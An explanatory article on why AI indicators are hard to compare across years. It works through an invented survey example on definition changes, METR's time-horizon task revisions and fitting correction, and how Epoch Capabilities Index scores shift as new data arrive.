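# Comparing AI indicators across years: changing definitions, revised data and the choice of baseline

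## Indicators, revisions and breaks in a series

An AI indicator is a number that an organization reports repeatedly to represent some aspect of artificial intelligence. Examples include the best model's score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks), the amount of computation developers use to train a model, and the share of a country's businesses that report using AI. An indicator's successive values form a series.

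AI indicators are always proxies. Researchers cannot observe capability directly, so they count correct answers, and the count can rise without a matching rise in capability. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) raise this concern in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, which examines how far AI has taken over AI research itself. The existing data are mostly benchmark scores, which may not reflect automation in real laboratories, so the paper proposes other metrics, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital rather than staff.

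A single value is hard to interpret. A score of 60% means little to someone who has never seen the questions, but if the best score a year earlier was 20%, they can see how fast scores are rising and project the trend forward. Forecasters do this, and they also watch for changes in the rate of progress, such as the speed-up in April 2024 that the research group Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Governments have their own reasons to track AI over time. The European Union's AI Act mandates regular monitoring, as the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization of mostly rich countries, notes in presenting its AI Capability Indicators. These indicators compare AI with human abilities on nine scales. The OECD fixed its first ratings in November 2024 and planned regular updates from the start of 2026 to keep up with the technology.

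Part of the difference between this year's number and last year's often comes from how the indicator was measured, but both uses rest on the assumption that the difference reflects a change in the world.

### Where a change can come from

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a framework from political science that distinguishes a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments used to measure it, and the resulting measurements. The choice of population and sample traditionally sits outside that framework, but they argue that it strongly affects what the results mean. Comparing values in a series therefore involves keeping all five of these separate.

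In a survey of business use of AI, the *quantity of interest* is how much businesses rely on AI. The *definition* narrows this to something countable, such as the share of firms that used machine learning or a chatbot in the past month. The *instrument* is the questionnaire, the *coverage* is the set of firms included, and the *published estimate* is the weighted average of the answers. A benchmark has the same parts, but its instrument is more complicated. It includes the test questions, the grading script and the elicitation, which consists of the prompts, tools, surrounding software and budget of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) that testers use to try to get a model's best performance.

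Definition drift is a change in what an indicator counts while its name stays the same. It can move a series even when the quantity of interest has not changed. AI indicators are prone to it because AI has no clear boundary. Ray Perrault, one of the creators of the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics, gave the example of self-driving cars to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI. AI matters to these cars but makes up a fairly small share of the cost of building one. If an analyst counts the whole investment in them as AI one year and only the software the next, reported AI investment falls even though investors have done nothing different.

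Changes to the other parts of an indicator can also affect its value. The same model may score higher if testers give it a larger token budget. If large firms use more AI than small ones, dropping small firms from a survey will probably raise reported AI use. This is a composition effect, a change in an average that comes from counting different items. New weights will change the published figure even if the raw answers stay the same.

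### An adoption rate that doubles

Suppose a statistics office surveys 2,000 firms and reports that 10% use AI. A year later it surveys another 2,000 and reports 20%. The apparent doubling may partly reflect two changes the office made between the surveys. It used to ask whether a firm used AI to produce its goods or services, and it now asks about AI for any purpose, including office chores. It also moved the survey online, where larger firms are more likely to respond. Firms with fewer than ten employees made up 80% of the old sample, matching their share of all firms in the country, but only 60% of the new one.

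These are the (invented) figures behind the headline:

| | Small firms using AI | Larger firms using AI | Small firms' share of sample | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, old question, old sample | 8% | 18% | 80% | 10% |
| Year 2, old question, old sample | 11% | 21% | 80% | 13% |
| Year 2, new question, old sample | 14% | 29% | 80% | 17% |
| Year 2, new question, new sample | 14% | 29% | 60% | 20% |

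Each overall rate is a weighted average; the last, for instance, is 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 29 = 20. In table order, real growth added 3 percentage points, the wider question 4 and the changed sample 3. Adoption as the office first defined it grew by 30%, although the overall rate doubled.

The split between question and sample is slightly arbitrary because it depends on which change is counted first. If the office had asked the new sample the old question, it would have found 0.6 × 11 + 0.4 × 21 = 15%, so changing the sample first adds 2 points and changing the question afterwards adds 5. One point comes from the two changes combined, because the new sample has a greater share of larger firms and the wider question raises their figure most. The total is 7 points in either order.

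The office publishes only the top and bottom rows of the table. Readers can't work out the middle rows from these, because they have only the total rise of ten points and three unknown parts. To fill in the middle rows, the office needs two more kinds of data. It could ask a random half of the firms the old question in year 2, which would isolate the effect of the wording. It could also record the size of every firm, so that it can reweight the new sample to the old mix. Reweighting by size assumes that the small firms that answer online resemble other small firms, which may well be false because firms that like computers are more likely to answer online surveys. Running the full old survey alongside the new one for a while avoids that assumption. According to the OECD's *Data and Metadata Reporting and Presentation Handbook* (2007), a guide for statistical agencies, such parallel runs are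 the most common approach, but their cost severely limits how often agencies do them and for how long.

With only 1,000 firms answering the old question in year 2, the estimate of 3 points of real growth has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 5.5 points. This uncertainty gives official statisticians a strong reason to leave a survey unchanged. Van den Brakel, Zhang and Tam (2020), in *Measuring Discontinuities in Time Series Obtained with Repeated Sample Surveys*, observe that comparability is often the argument for keeping a survey unchanged as long as possible, but that a redesign is inevitable from time to time and it is then important to quantify its effect.

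### Revisions, breaks and other terms

A *vintage* is the whole series as it stood when its publisher released it on a given date. A *revision* is a change to a value already published for a given period or model. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of vintages for American economic data, and the FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* gives an example from it. The first figures for September 2017, a month with two hurricanes, showed employment falling by 33,000. The next two releases showed gains instead, of up to 38,000. Anyone judging a decision made that October needs the October vintage, even though its September figure was wrong.

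The OECD handbook lists eight reasons for revisions. Most involve better source data, routine recalculation, or new methods and definitions, and the last is correcting mistakes. Apart from seasonal adjustment, nearly all have a counterpart in AI data.

A *break in a series* is a point where the measurement changed, so the values before and after it are not directly comparable. The handbook distinguishes breaks from sudden changes in the world, such as a war or a new tax, and advises against joining the points of a line graph across a break. The invented survey above has a break but no revision, because the 10% for year 1 has not been changed. If the office recomputed year 1 by the new method, that would be a revision made to remove the break.

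The *baseline* is the starting date, reference group or fixed level against which someone measures change. A series that runs 5, 10, 13 has grown by 160% if the baseline is the first value and by 30% if it is the second. An *anchor* is an item whose value analysts hold fixed so that a scale keeps its position and units, as the freezing and boiling points of water once did for the Celsius scale. Anchors also help with linking, which means using what two different tests have in common to place their results on one scale.

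A test is *saturated* when nearly all the best systems pass it, so that it no longer tells them apart. The series then flattens whether or not the systems are still improving. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language-model benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the statistical noise in that gap. They found high or very high saturation in 29. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. To keep a few enormous tests from dominating, they replaced the number of questions in each test with its square root, so that a test of 900 questions counts as if it had 30. This makes the noise look larger and saturation more common. When they used the full number of questions, only 18.3% of the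 benchmarks stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, though the ranking from least to most saturated barely changed. The count of 29 therefore depends a good deal on how saturation is defined.

### The upkeep of a series

In June 2017 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, opened a public collection of AI progress measurements. Its leader, Peter Eckersley, wrote in *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project* that he wanted to know the ratio of hype to real progress, and the funder Open Philanthropy had recommended a grant of $199,000 for preliminary work on such questions. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) sorted the field into problems, metrics for each problem and dated scores, and drew on eight earlier collections. Scores from the Loebner Prize, a yearly chatbot contest, were hard to compare across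 years because the organizers had to write new test questions each time. Eckersley and Nasser called these scores "not stable" and suggested that the organizers also give each new set of questions to the best entrants of earlier years. They made a rule for dating results from papers with several versions, but admitted that they had not checked their first hundred or so entries against it. They hoped that volunteers would take over the project, since there were "a tiny number of us and this is a large task". The collection was active only during 2017, and EFF now keeps it as an archive. Papers with Code, a far larger collection with 1,500 leaderboards, shut down in July 2025, according to Coursera's *Papers With Code*. Niels, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who has been reviving it, has AI agents read the papers and still verifies the results himself. Agents can evidently do much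 of the work of adding new results, but somebody also has to recheck old entries whenever a paper, a test or a definition changes, and this stops when a collection is abandoned.

### Growth rates and doubling times

Many AI series grow roughly exponentially, which means that they multiply by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Some authors state the pace as a doubling time and others as a growth factor per year. The conversion is

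yearly growth factor = 2^(365 / doubling time in days).

A quantity that doubles every 200 days goes through 365/200 = 1.825 doublings a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^1.825, or about 3.5. A quantity that quadruples every year doubles twice a year, or every 182.5 days.

Suppose a new estimate shortens the doubling time by 20%, from 200 days to 160. The number of doublings per year is 365 divided by the doubling time in days, so it rises by a factor of 1/0.8 = 1.25, from 1.825 to about 2.28. Growth is therefore 25% faster, measured by the slope of the line on a logarithmic chart. The yearly growth factor rises by 37%, from 3.54 to 4.86. All three percentages describe the same change, so a headline writer can choose the most striking one. The gap also widens with time. After three years, the slower pace gives about 44-fold growth and the faster one about 115-fold.

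The same arithmetic gives the error that a break can introduce into a trend. Suppose a quantity doubles every year, but its compilers widen their definition halfway through a two-year series, making every later figure twice as large. The series then shows three doublings in 730 days instead of two, and the apparent doubling time is 243 days instead of 365. If the compilers had also recomputed the earlier figures, every value would be twice as large and the doubling time would still be 365 days. The error is much smaller in a ten-year series, where the same uncorrected break would give eleven doublings instead of ten and a doubling time of 332 days, but most AI series are short.

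## METR's time horizon: a new task suite and a faster trend

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests how well AI models complete long tasks on their own. Its best-known indicator is the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. AI researchers and Wall Street investors study its chart of time horizons for signs that progress is speeding up or slowing down, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*. In January 2026 METR changed the tasks behind the chart, and one of its main growth rates rose by half although no new model had come out. METR published the old and new values side by side, so readers can trace much of the difference to its causes.

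### How METR computes a time horizon

Models from 2025 would saturate any test easy enough for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. METR therefore combines three sets of tasks and measures each task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. The easiest set has 66 single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds. The largest, HCAST, covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench has five research problems that can take an expert a full working day. One of the longest tasks, writing a program that matches payments arriving from different time zones and in different currencies, took experts 23 hours 37 minutes on average, according to Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph*.

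METR measures a task's length by paying specialists to do it, timing them, and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours. Nguyen and Fithian, two Berkeley statisticians who reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), report that a typical task gets about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and used a length assigned by an expert instead.

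Each model then tries every task several times, usually six to eight. A script marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. Longer tasks are harder on the whole, so METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the task's length, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, t/h is 1, so the probability of success is one half whatever β is. METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar tasks.

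The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, (t/h)^β must equal 1/4, so t = h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, values that roughly reproduce METR's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes.

A two-hour horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean that the model has a 50% chance of passing every two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always passed about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

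METR estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date, using the models that were the best of their time. The slope gives the doubling time, which was about seven months when METR first published the chart in March 2025.

### What changed in version 1.1

METR released version 1.1 in January 2026. The suite grew from 170 to 228 tasks, as METR added 73, all from HCAST, and removed 15. It also changed the definition, the human time or both for another 53, so only 102 tasks are the same in both versions. The number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only 5 of these 31 and estimated the rest. It also switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had written, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute.

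METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had version 1 values. Some of the others were no longer available, some needed large changes to the software that gives a model its tools, and some had been too far behind the best models to affect the trend. It published old and new values side by side for seven models, given here in minutes with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Released | Version 1 | Version 1.1 | Change |
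|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | November 2023 | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
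| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

The estimates for both GPT-4 models fell, and those for all the 2025 models rose. Only the November 2023 GPT-4's new estimate is outside its old interval, but this pattern matters more for the trend than the size of any one change. GPT-5's horizon was 16 times as long as the November 2023 GPT-4's in version 1 and is 59 times as long in version 1.1. These two models were released 21 months apart, and on their own they imply a doubling time of about 159 days on the old values and 109 days on the new ones.

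METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. This could easily shift the time horizons of old and new models in opposite directions. If the added tasks of a few minutes were harder for AI than old tasks of the same human length, GPT-4's success rate would fall to 50% at a shorter task length. If the added long tasks were easier for AI than the old ones, GPT-5's would fall to 50% at a longer task length.

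The fall in GPT-4's horizon from 8.5 minutes to 3.6 may also reflect only a modest change in how often it passed. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the relationship from the data instead, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, a small change in a model's measured ability moves the 50% point a long way. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is also much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although the chart shows both as a tenfold gain. But when Nguyen and Fithian plotted their own estimates of ability without converting them into minutes, the points fell almost exactly on METR's chart after rescaling, so the chart seems to be a good record of ability even where the minutes on its axis are misleading.

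### Three start dates, three trends

The trend since 2023 steepened considerably, while the trend since 2019 did not change. The doubling times below are METR's, and the yearly factors follow from the formula in the previous section.

| Start of trend | Doubling time, version 1 | Doubling time, version 1.1 | Yearly factor, version 1 | Yearly factor, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 | 3.6 |
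| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 10 | 17 |

METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid, a figure that refers to the fall in the doubling time. Progress is 26% faster in doublings per year, and the yearly growth factor is 50% larger.

The long trend barely moved because METR did not re-run its oldest models. GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 needed too many changes to work with the new setup, so METR kept their version 1 values and appended the new values. These three points anchor the start of a trend line that spans nearly seven years. The joined series has a break just before GPT-4, where the new values are lower, and its points fit a straight line slightly less well than before.

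It's hard to say what a full re-run would have shown. Over almost seven years, the horizon doubled twelve or thirteen times. If the earliest value had halved, as the GPT-4 values roughly did, the extra doubling would have shortened the doubling time to about 182 days. But the oldest models might have kept nearly the same scores. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, puts GPT-3.5's horizon at only about 30 seconds, and METR added no tasks to the set covering 1 to 30 seconds. Either way, the match between 195.8 and 196.5 days is weak evidence that the two suites agree.

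METR notes that the new doubling time since 2023 lies inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days, but adds that this is less reassuring than it sounds. METR computes the interval by repeatedly redrawing task families, tasks and attempts at random, which shows how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks. The two suites share most of their tasks, so their results should differ by less than that. The sets of models also differ, with 17 record-setting models in version 1 and 11 in version 1.1, so a small part of the steeper trend could come from the different mix of models.

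The choice of start date affects the measured growth rate even more than the revision does. In version 1.1, the yearly growth factor ranges from 3.6 to 17 depending on the start date. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, put the current pace at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The new tasks made the acceleration look sharper, but they can't be the whole reason for it, because growth also speeds up in the earlier version and in Epoch AI's separate index of general capability.

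### Testing the software change on its own

Like the statistics office in the invented survey, METR changed two things at once, but it ran three models on every combination of old and new tasks with old and new software. These are the resulting horizons in minutes:

| | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
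| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |

The last column differs slightly from the published 1.1 values of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 121 minutes for o3. For o3, the new tasks add 22 minutes under the old software and 41 under the new. The new software subtracts 16 minutes on the old tasks and adds 3 on the new ones. As in the survey, the effect attributed to each change depends on which is made first, although some of the difference is random variation between runs.

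METR tested two more models on the old tasks only. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 122 minutes under Vivaria and 164 under Inspect, while Claude Opus 4.5's was 289 under Vivaria and 270 under Inspect. METR also compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria, perhaps because its prompts or tools suited them, and the other three models showed no significant difference. METR concluded that the new software accounts for a relatively small share of the revisions.

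This seems right for the trend, since the change in software raised the horizons of some recent models and lowered those of others. It is less clear for weak models, because GPT-4o's horizon fell by a third on the old tasks when only the software changed. But METR was still using Vivaria when it ran a March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the new tasks, shortly before OpenAI withdrew that model. Its 35% drop therefore probably came from the change in tasks.

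### The March 2026 correction

Five weeks after the release, METR found a mistake in its curve fitting. Its code used regularization, a penalty meant to stop a model from fitting noise. METR explained later that month that the penalty grew with the square of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

A curve that is too flat makes the horizons of strong models too long and those of weak models too short. A strong model passes most of the short tasks, and a flatter curve falls from those high success rates to 50% at a longer task length. A weak model fails most of the tasks, and a flatter curve through those failures reaches 50% at a shorter task length. The correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

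The mistake had therefore made the trend look slightly steeper than it was. Lowering the last value by 20% removes about a third of a doubling, which over three years lengthens a doubling time of 131 days to about 136. METR applied the correction to every model, so it did not add another break to the series.

METR then looked for other choices that could matter as much. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the series at the time, which had a corrected horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. The horizon fell even though the model's record had improved, because failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve. Using other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by as much as 100%.

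METR also recalculated the horizons without the 15% of tasks that are publicly available online. Most models' horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, or almost five hours, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded between 0% and 50% of the time, and Opus 4.6 succeeded between 86% and 100%. METR attributes this to Opus 4.6 being good at optimization, which these tasks reward. Training on the public tasks could also explain the higher scores, though Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign in simple checks that the model had memorized the RE-Bench ones.

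The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks listed as longest probably rank so high partly because someone overestimated their length, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower the top horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out any reduction from 0 to 60%.

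Most of these alternatives would lower the recent values and so flatten the trend a little. But the doubling time is much steadier than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people raised or lowered them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, because an error that multiplies all the horizons by the same number does not change it. An error that grows with task length would change it, for example if METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people. ErnestScribbler could not test for that and asked METR for the data.

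When METR changed its task suite, the doubling time since 2023 fell by 21%, more than in any of ErnestScribbler's variations. METR also considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty for individual time horizons than any choice in the analysis.

### The 16-hour ceiling

To find the task length at which a model's success rate crosses 50%, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that length. Once a model passes most of the longest tasks, METR can tell from the data that the model's horizon is long but can no longer set an upper limit on it.

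Version 1.1 relieved this problem for a few weeks. Under version 1, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 11.5 times the lower end. The additional long tasks cut this ratio to 4.3. In February METR published its first estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, about 14.5 hours with an interval of 6 to 98 hours. Lee reported that the March correction changed the estimate to 12 hours and the interval to 5 to 66 hours, which still left the upper end more than ten times the lower. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote David Rein of METR. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the new suite "nearly saturated".

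In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added a notice to the chart that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". No task in the suite is longer than 30 hours, so an upper limit of 55 or 98 hours comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. Because the 16-hour figure is a minimum, a trend line fitted to it as an ordinary estimate will be too flat if the true value is much higher.

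Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objected that the suite had run out of long enough tasks only at the 50% level, and that requiring 80% or 95% success would leave plenty of room. He is right that there is room, since the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview on METR's chart is about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, and the suite has many longer tasks. But the March analysis showed that the 80% horizon is more sensitive to the shape of the curve, so switching to it would replace one source of error with another. METR has said that a 99% horizon would need many more very short tasks and would be more sensitive to broken ones.

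### Whose tasks?

METR argues that version 1.1 corrected faults in the earlier suite. Most of the tasks it removed or altered had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The new tasks had gone through METR's quality checks, and having more long tasks narrowed the intervals around the estimates for the best models. METR acknowledged that it had no rigid criteria for choosing tasks and that the new suite therefore measures a slightly different quantity, but it considered the improvement worth the change.

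The argument for revising the suite is convincing when the aim is to measure the latest models. An organization that knows a scoring script is wrong should fix it, and a suite with 14 long tasks could not have measured new models for much longer. The argument is less convincing as a reason to compare growth rates between the versions, because the new mix of tasks is a case of definition drift, even though METR announced and measured it. Readers can still compare models within version 1.1, which has recomputed values for the period since 2023 on both sides of the change.

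Critics object to the kind of task that gets into either version. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin calls the tasks contrived and the group of people METR timed small and unrepresentative. METR itself lists several ways the tasks differ from real work: a script can score them, they involve no other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource. Naam argues that requiring automatic scoring selects for clear-cut tasks and leaves out the messiness of ordinary work. Quality control may strengthen this effect, because dropping confusing tasks improves the test but makes it less like people's jobs, which are full of such tasks. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks.

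Naam compares the benchmark with records from inside AI companies. He calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from METR's data are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. The task lengths aren't fully comparable, because the people METR timed came to each task without background, like new hires, and Naam notes that a specialist might need only a tenth of the time. The METR-based horizons are also projections from another index rather than test results. Still, a tenfold difference would explain only part of the gap. Naam also finds that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's extrapolated trend, and a constant difference between the two kinds of task can't explain that.

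### The suite of November 2026

In July 2026, METR tried a different unit, the *expenditure horizon*, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300 on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. These results can't extend the old chart because nobody has a rate for converting dollars spent on one project into hours on 228 tasks.

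*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, reported the time horizon again. The new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models did worse on the tasks that call for judgment. METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the other tasks, recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete work that takes a person about a week, and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, attributes both figures to the news site The Information.

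A doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about 10 a year. Both news reports compared the update with an original chart that they said showed a doubling roughly every four months. But the chart METR published in March 2025 showed a doubling every seven months since 2019. Four months is close to version 1.1's figure of 4.3 months for the period since 2023. The new rate is nearly twice as fast as the seven-month trend but only about a fifth faster than the 4.3-month one. Even the smaller difference may partly come from the new tasks. To find out how much, METR would need to run the same models on both suites, as it did in January.

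## The Epoch Capabilities Index: past scores that change with new data

METR changed its tasks twice in 2026 and told readers each time. Epoch AI's main indicator, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), changes more often and less visibly. It combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, and it has no maximum, so it can keep rising after individual benchmarks saturate. But any new test result can change scores that Epoch has already published. The score of Llama 2-7B, a small model that Meta released in July 2023, rose from 94 in December 2025 to 98 in September 2026, although the model had not changed.

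### Joining benchmarks through the models they share

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind the index. The team, from Epoch and Google DeepMind, took 1,324 scores that 179 models had achieved on 38 benchmarks and fitted one equation to all of them:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The fit estimates all three together from the scores, without using models' release dates or training compute.

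A benchmark's slope determines how quickly its scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of machine-learning programming tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. If a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models near its difficulty level well, but over a narrower range, since expected scores go from 20% to 80% within 13 points of capability, compared with 35 points on WeirdML.

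Solving the equation for capability gives

C − D = ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. This is how the method compares models that never took the same test. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an old test and a new one both have a slope of 0.1. An early model scores 50% on the old test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. A second model scores 88% on the old test, which puts it 20 points above the first. It also scores 27% on the new test, so the new test is 10 points harder than the second model is capable. A third model scores 73% on the new test, which puts it 10 points above that test. The third model is therefore 40 points above the first, although they have no test in common.

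The gap between the first and third models in this example depends on the second model. If someone reruns the second model on the new test and it scores 18% instead of 27%, the new test is 15 points above that model rather than 10. The gap between the first and third models then grows to 45 points, even though neither has a new result. In the real index, many models connect each pair of benchmarks, so a single result usually matters much less, but Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that scores may still shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed.

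The links are weakest where scores are extreme. Two models that score 99% and 100% on an easy test may be far apart in capability, and small errors in the test can reverse their order. When nearly every model fails a new benchmark, the data contain only the flat bottom of its curve, and Ho and colleagues think the fit then overestimates its difficulty. Epoch now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%.

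### Two models that never move

The benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose both. Adding 7 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the differences C − D unchanged. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope leaves α(C − D) unchanged. In both cases the equation predicts exactly the same scores.

In the paper, Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a common-sense reasoning test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The public index uses two anchors instead, holding Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two scales are related by

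ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − 1.81) / (2.65 − 1.81)

so one unit in the paper equals 23.8 points on the index. GPT-4, at 1.60 in the paper, comes out at 125.0.

Epoch gives no uncertainty interval for either anchor, since their values are fixed by definition. New information about the anchors changes other models' scores instead. Suppose new results raise GPT-5's capability on the paper's scale by 0.04, which widens the gap between the anchors from 0.84 to 0.88. GPT-5 stays at 150, but a model 1.5 units below Claude 3.5 Sonnet moves from 94.3 to 95.9, and a model above GPT-5 moves down.

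Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* used GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting as the upper anchor, but by December 2025 the anchor was GPT-5 on the high setting, which lets the model reason for longer. If the high setting had scored 151 on the original scale, the change would have shrunk every score's distance from 130 by about 5%. Aigazine reports that Epoch also used to score different settings of a model separately, and now takes the model's strongest result across all of them. Epoch has said it may revisit the anchors as new models and benchmarks come in.

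### The same models in two vintages

Epoch published a full table of scores with its December 2025 analysis of the trend and another with its analysis of September 2026. These are six of the models in both, with the stated intervals in brackets:

| Model | Released | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | July 2023 | 94.5 (68.3–103.4) | 98.4 (89.3–105.2) | +3.9 |
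| Llama 2-70B | July 2023 | 113.6 (96.2–117.4) | 113.6 (106.0–117.5) | −0.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 (114.6–132.7) | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | +0.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 140.5 (136.0–142.2) | 143.0 (140.0–144.5) | +2.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 152.0 (149.0–157.0) | 153.3 (151.7–155.1) | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 154.0 (151.5–158.4) | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | −0.9 |

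The gap between Llama 2-7B and Gemini 3 Pro shrank by 8%, from 59.5 points to 54.7. Most of the narrowing came from higher scores at the bottom of the scale. All 18 models that scored below 100 in December and are still in the September table rose by 2.6 to 11.1 points. Near and between the anchors, most scores changed by two points or less.

A change in the distance between the anchors can't explain this pattern on its own, because it would have shrunk every model's distance from 130 in the same proportion. Llama 2-7B's distance shrank by 11%, while Llama 2-70B's stayed at 16.4 points. The new fit must have changed the estimated gaps between the weaker models. There is little evidence for these estimates, because few of the benchmarks now in use can distinguish a model at 85 from one at 95.

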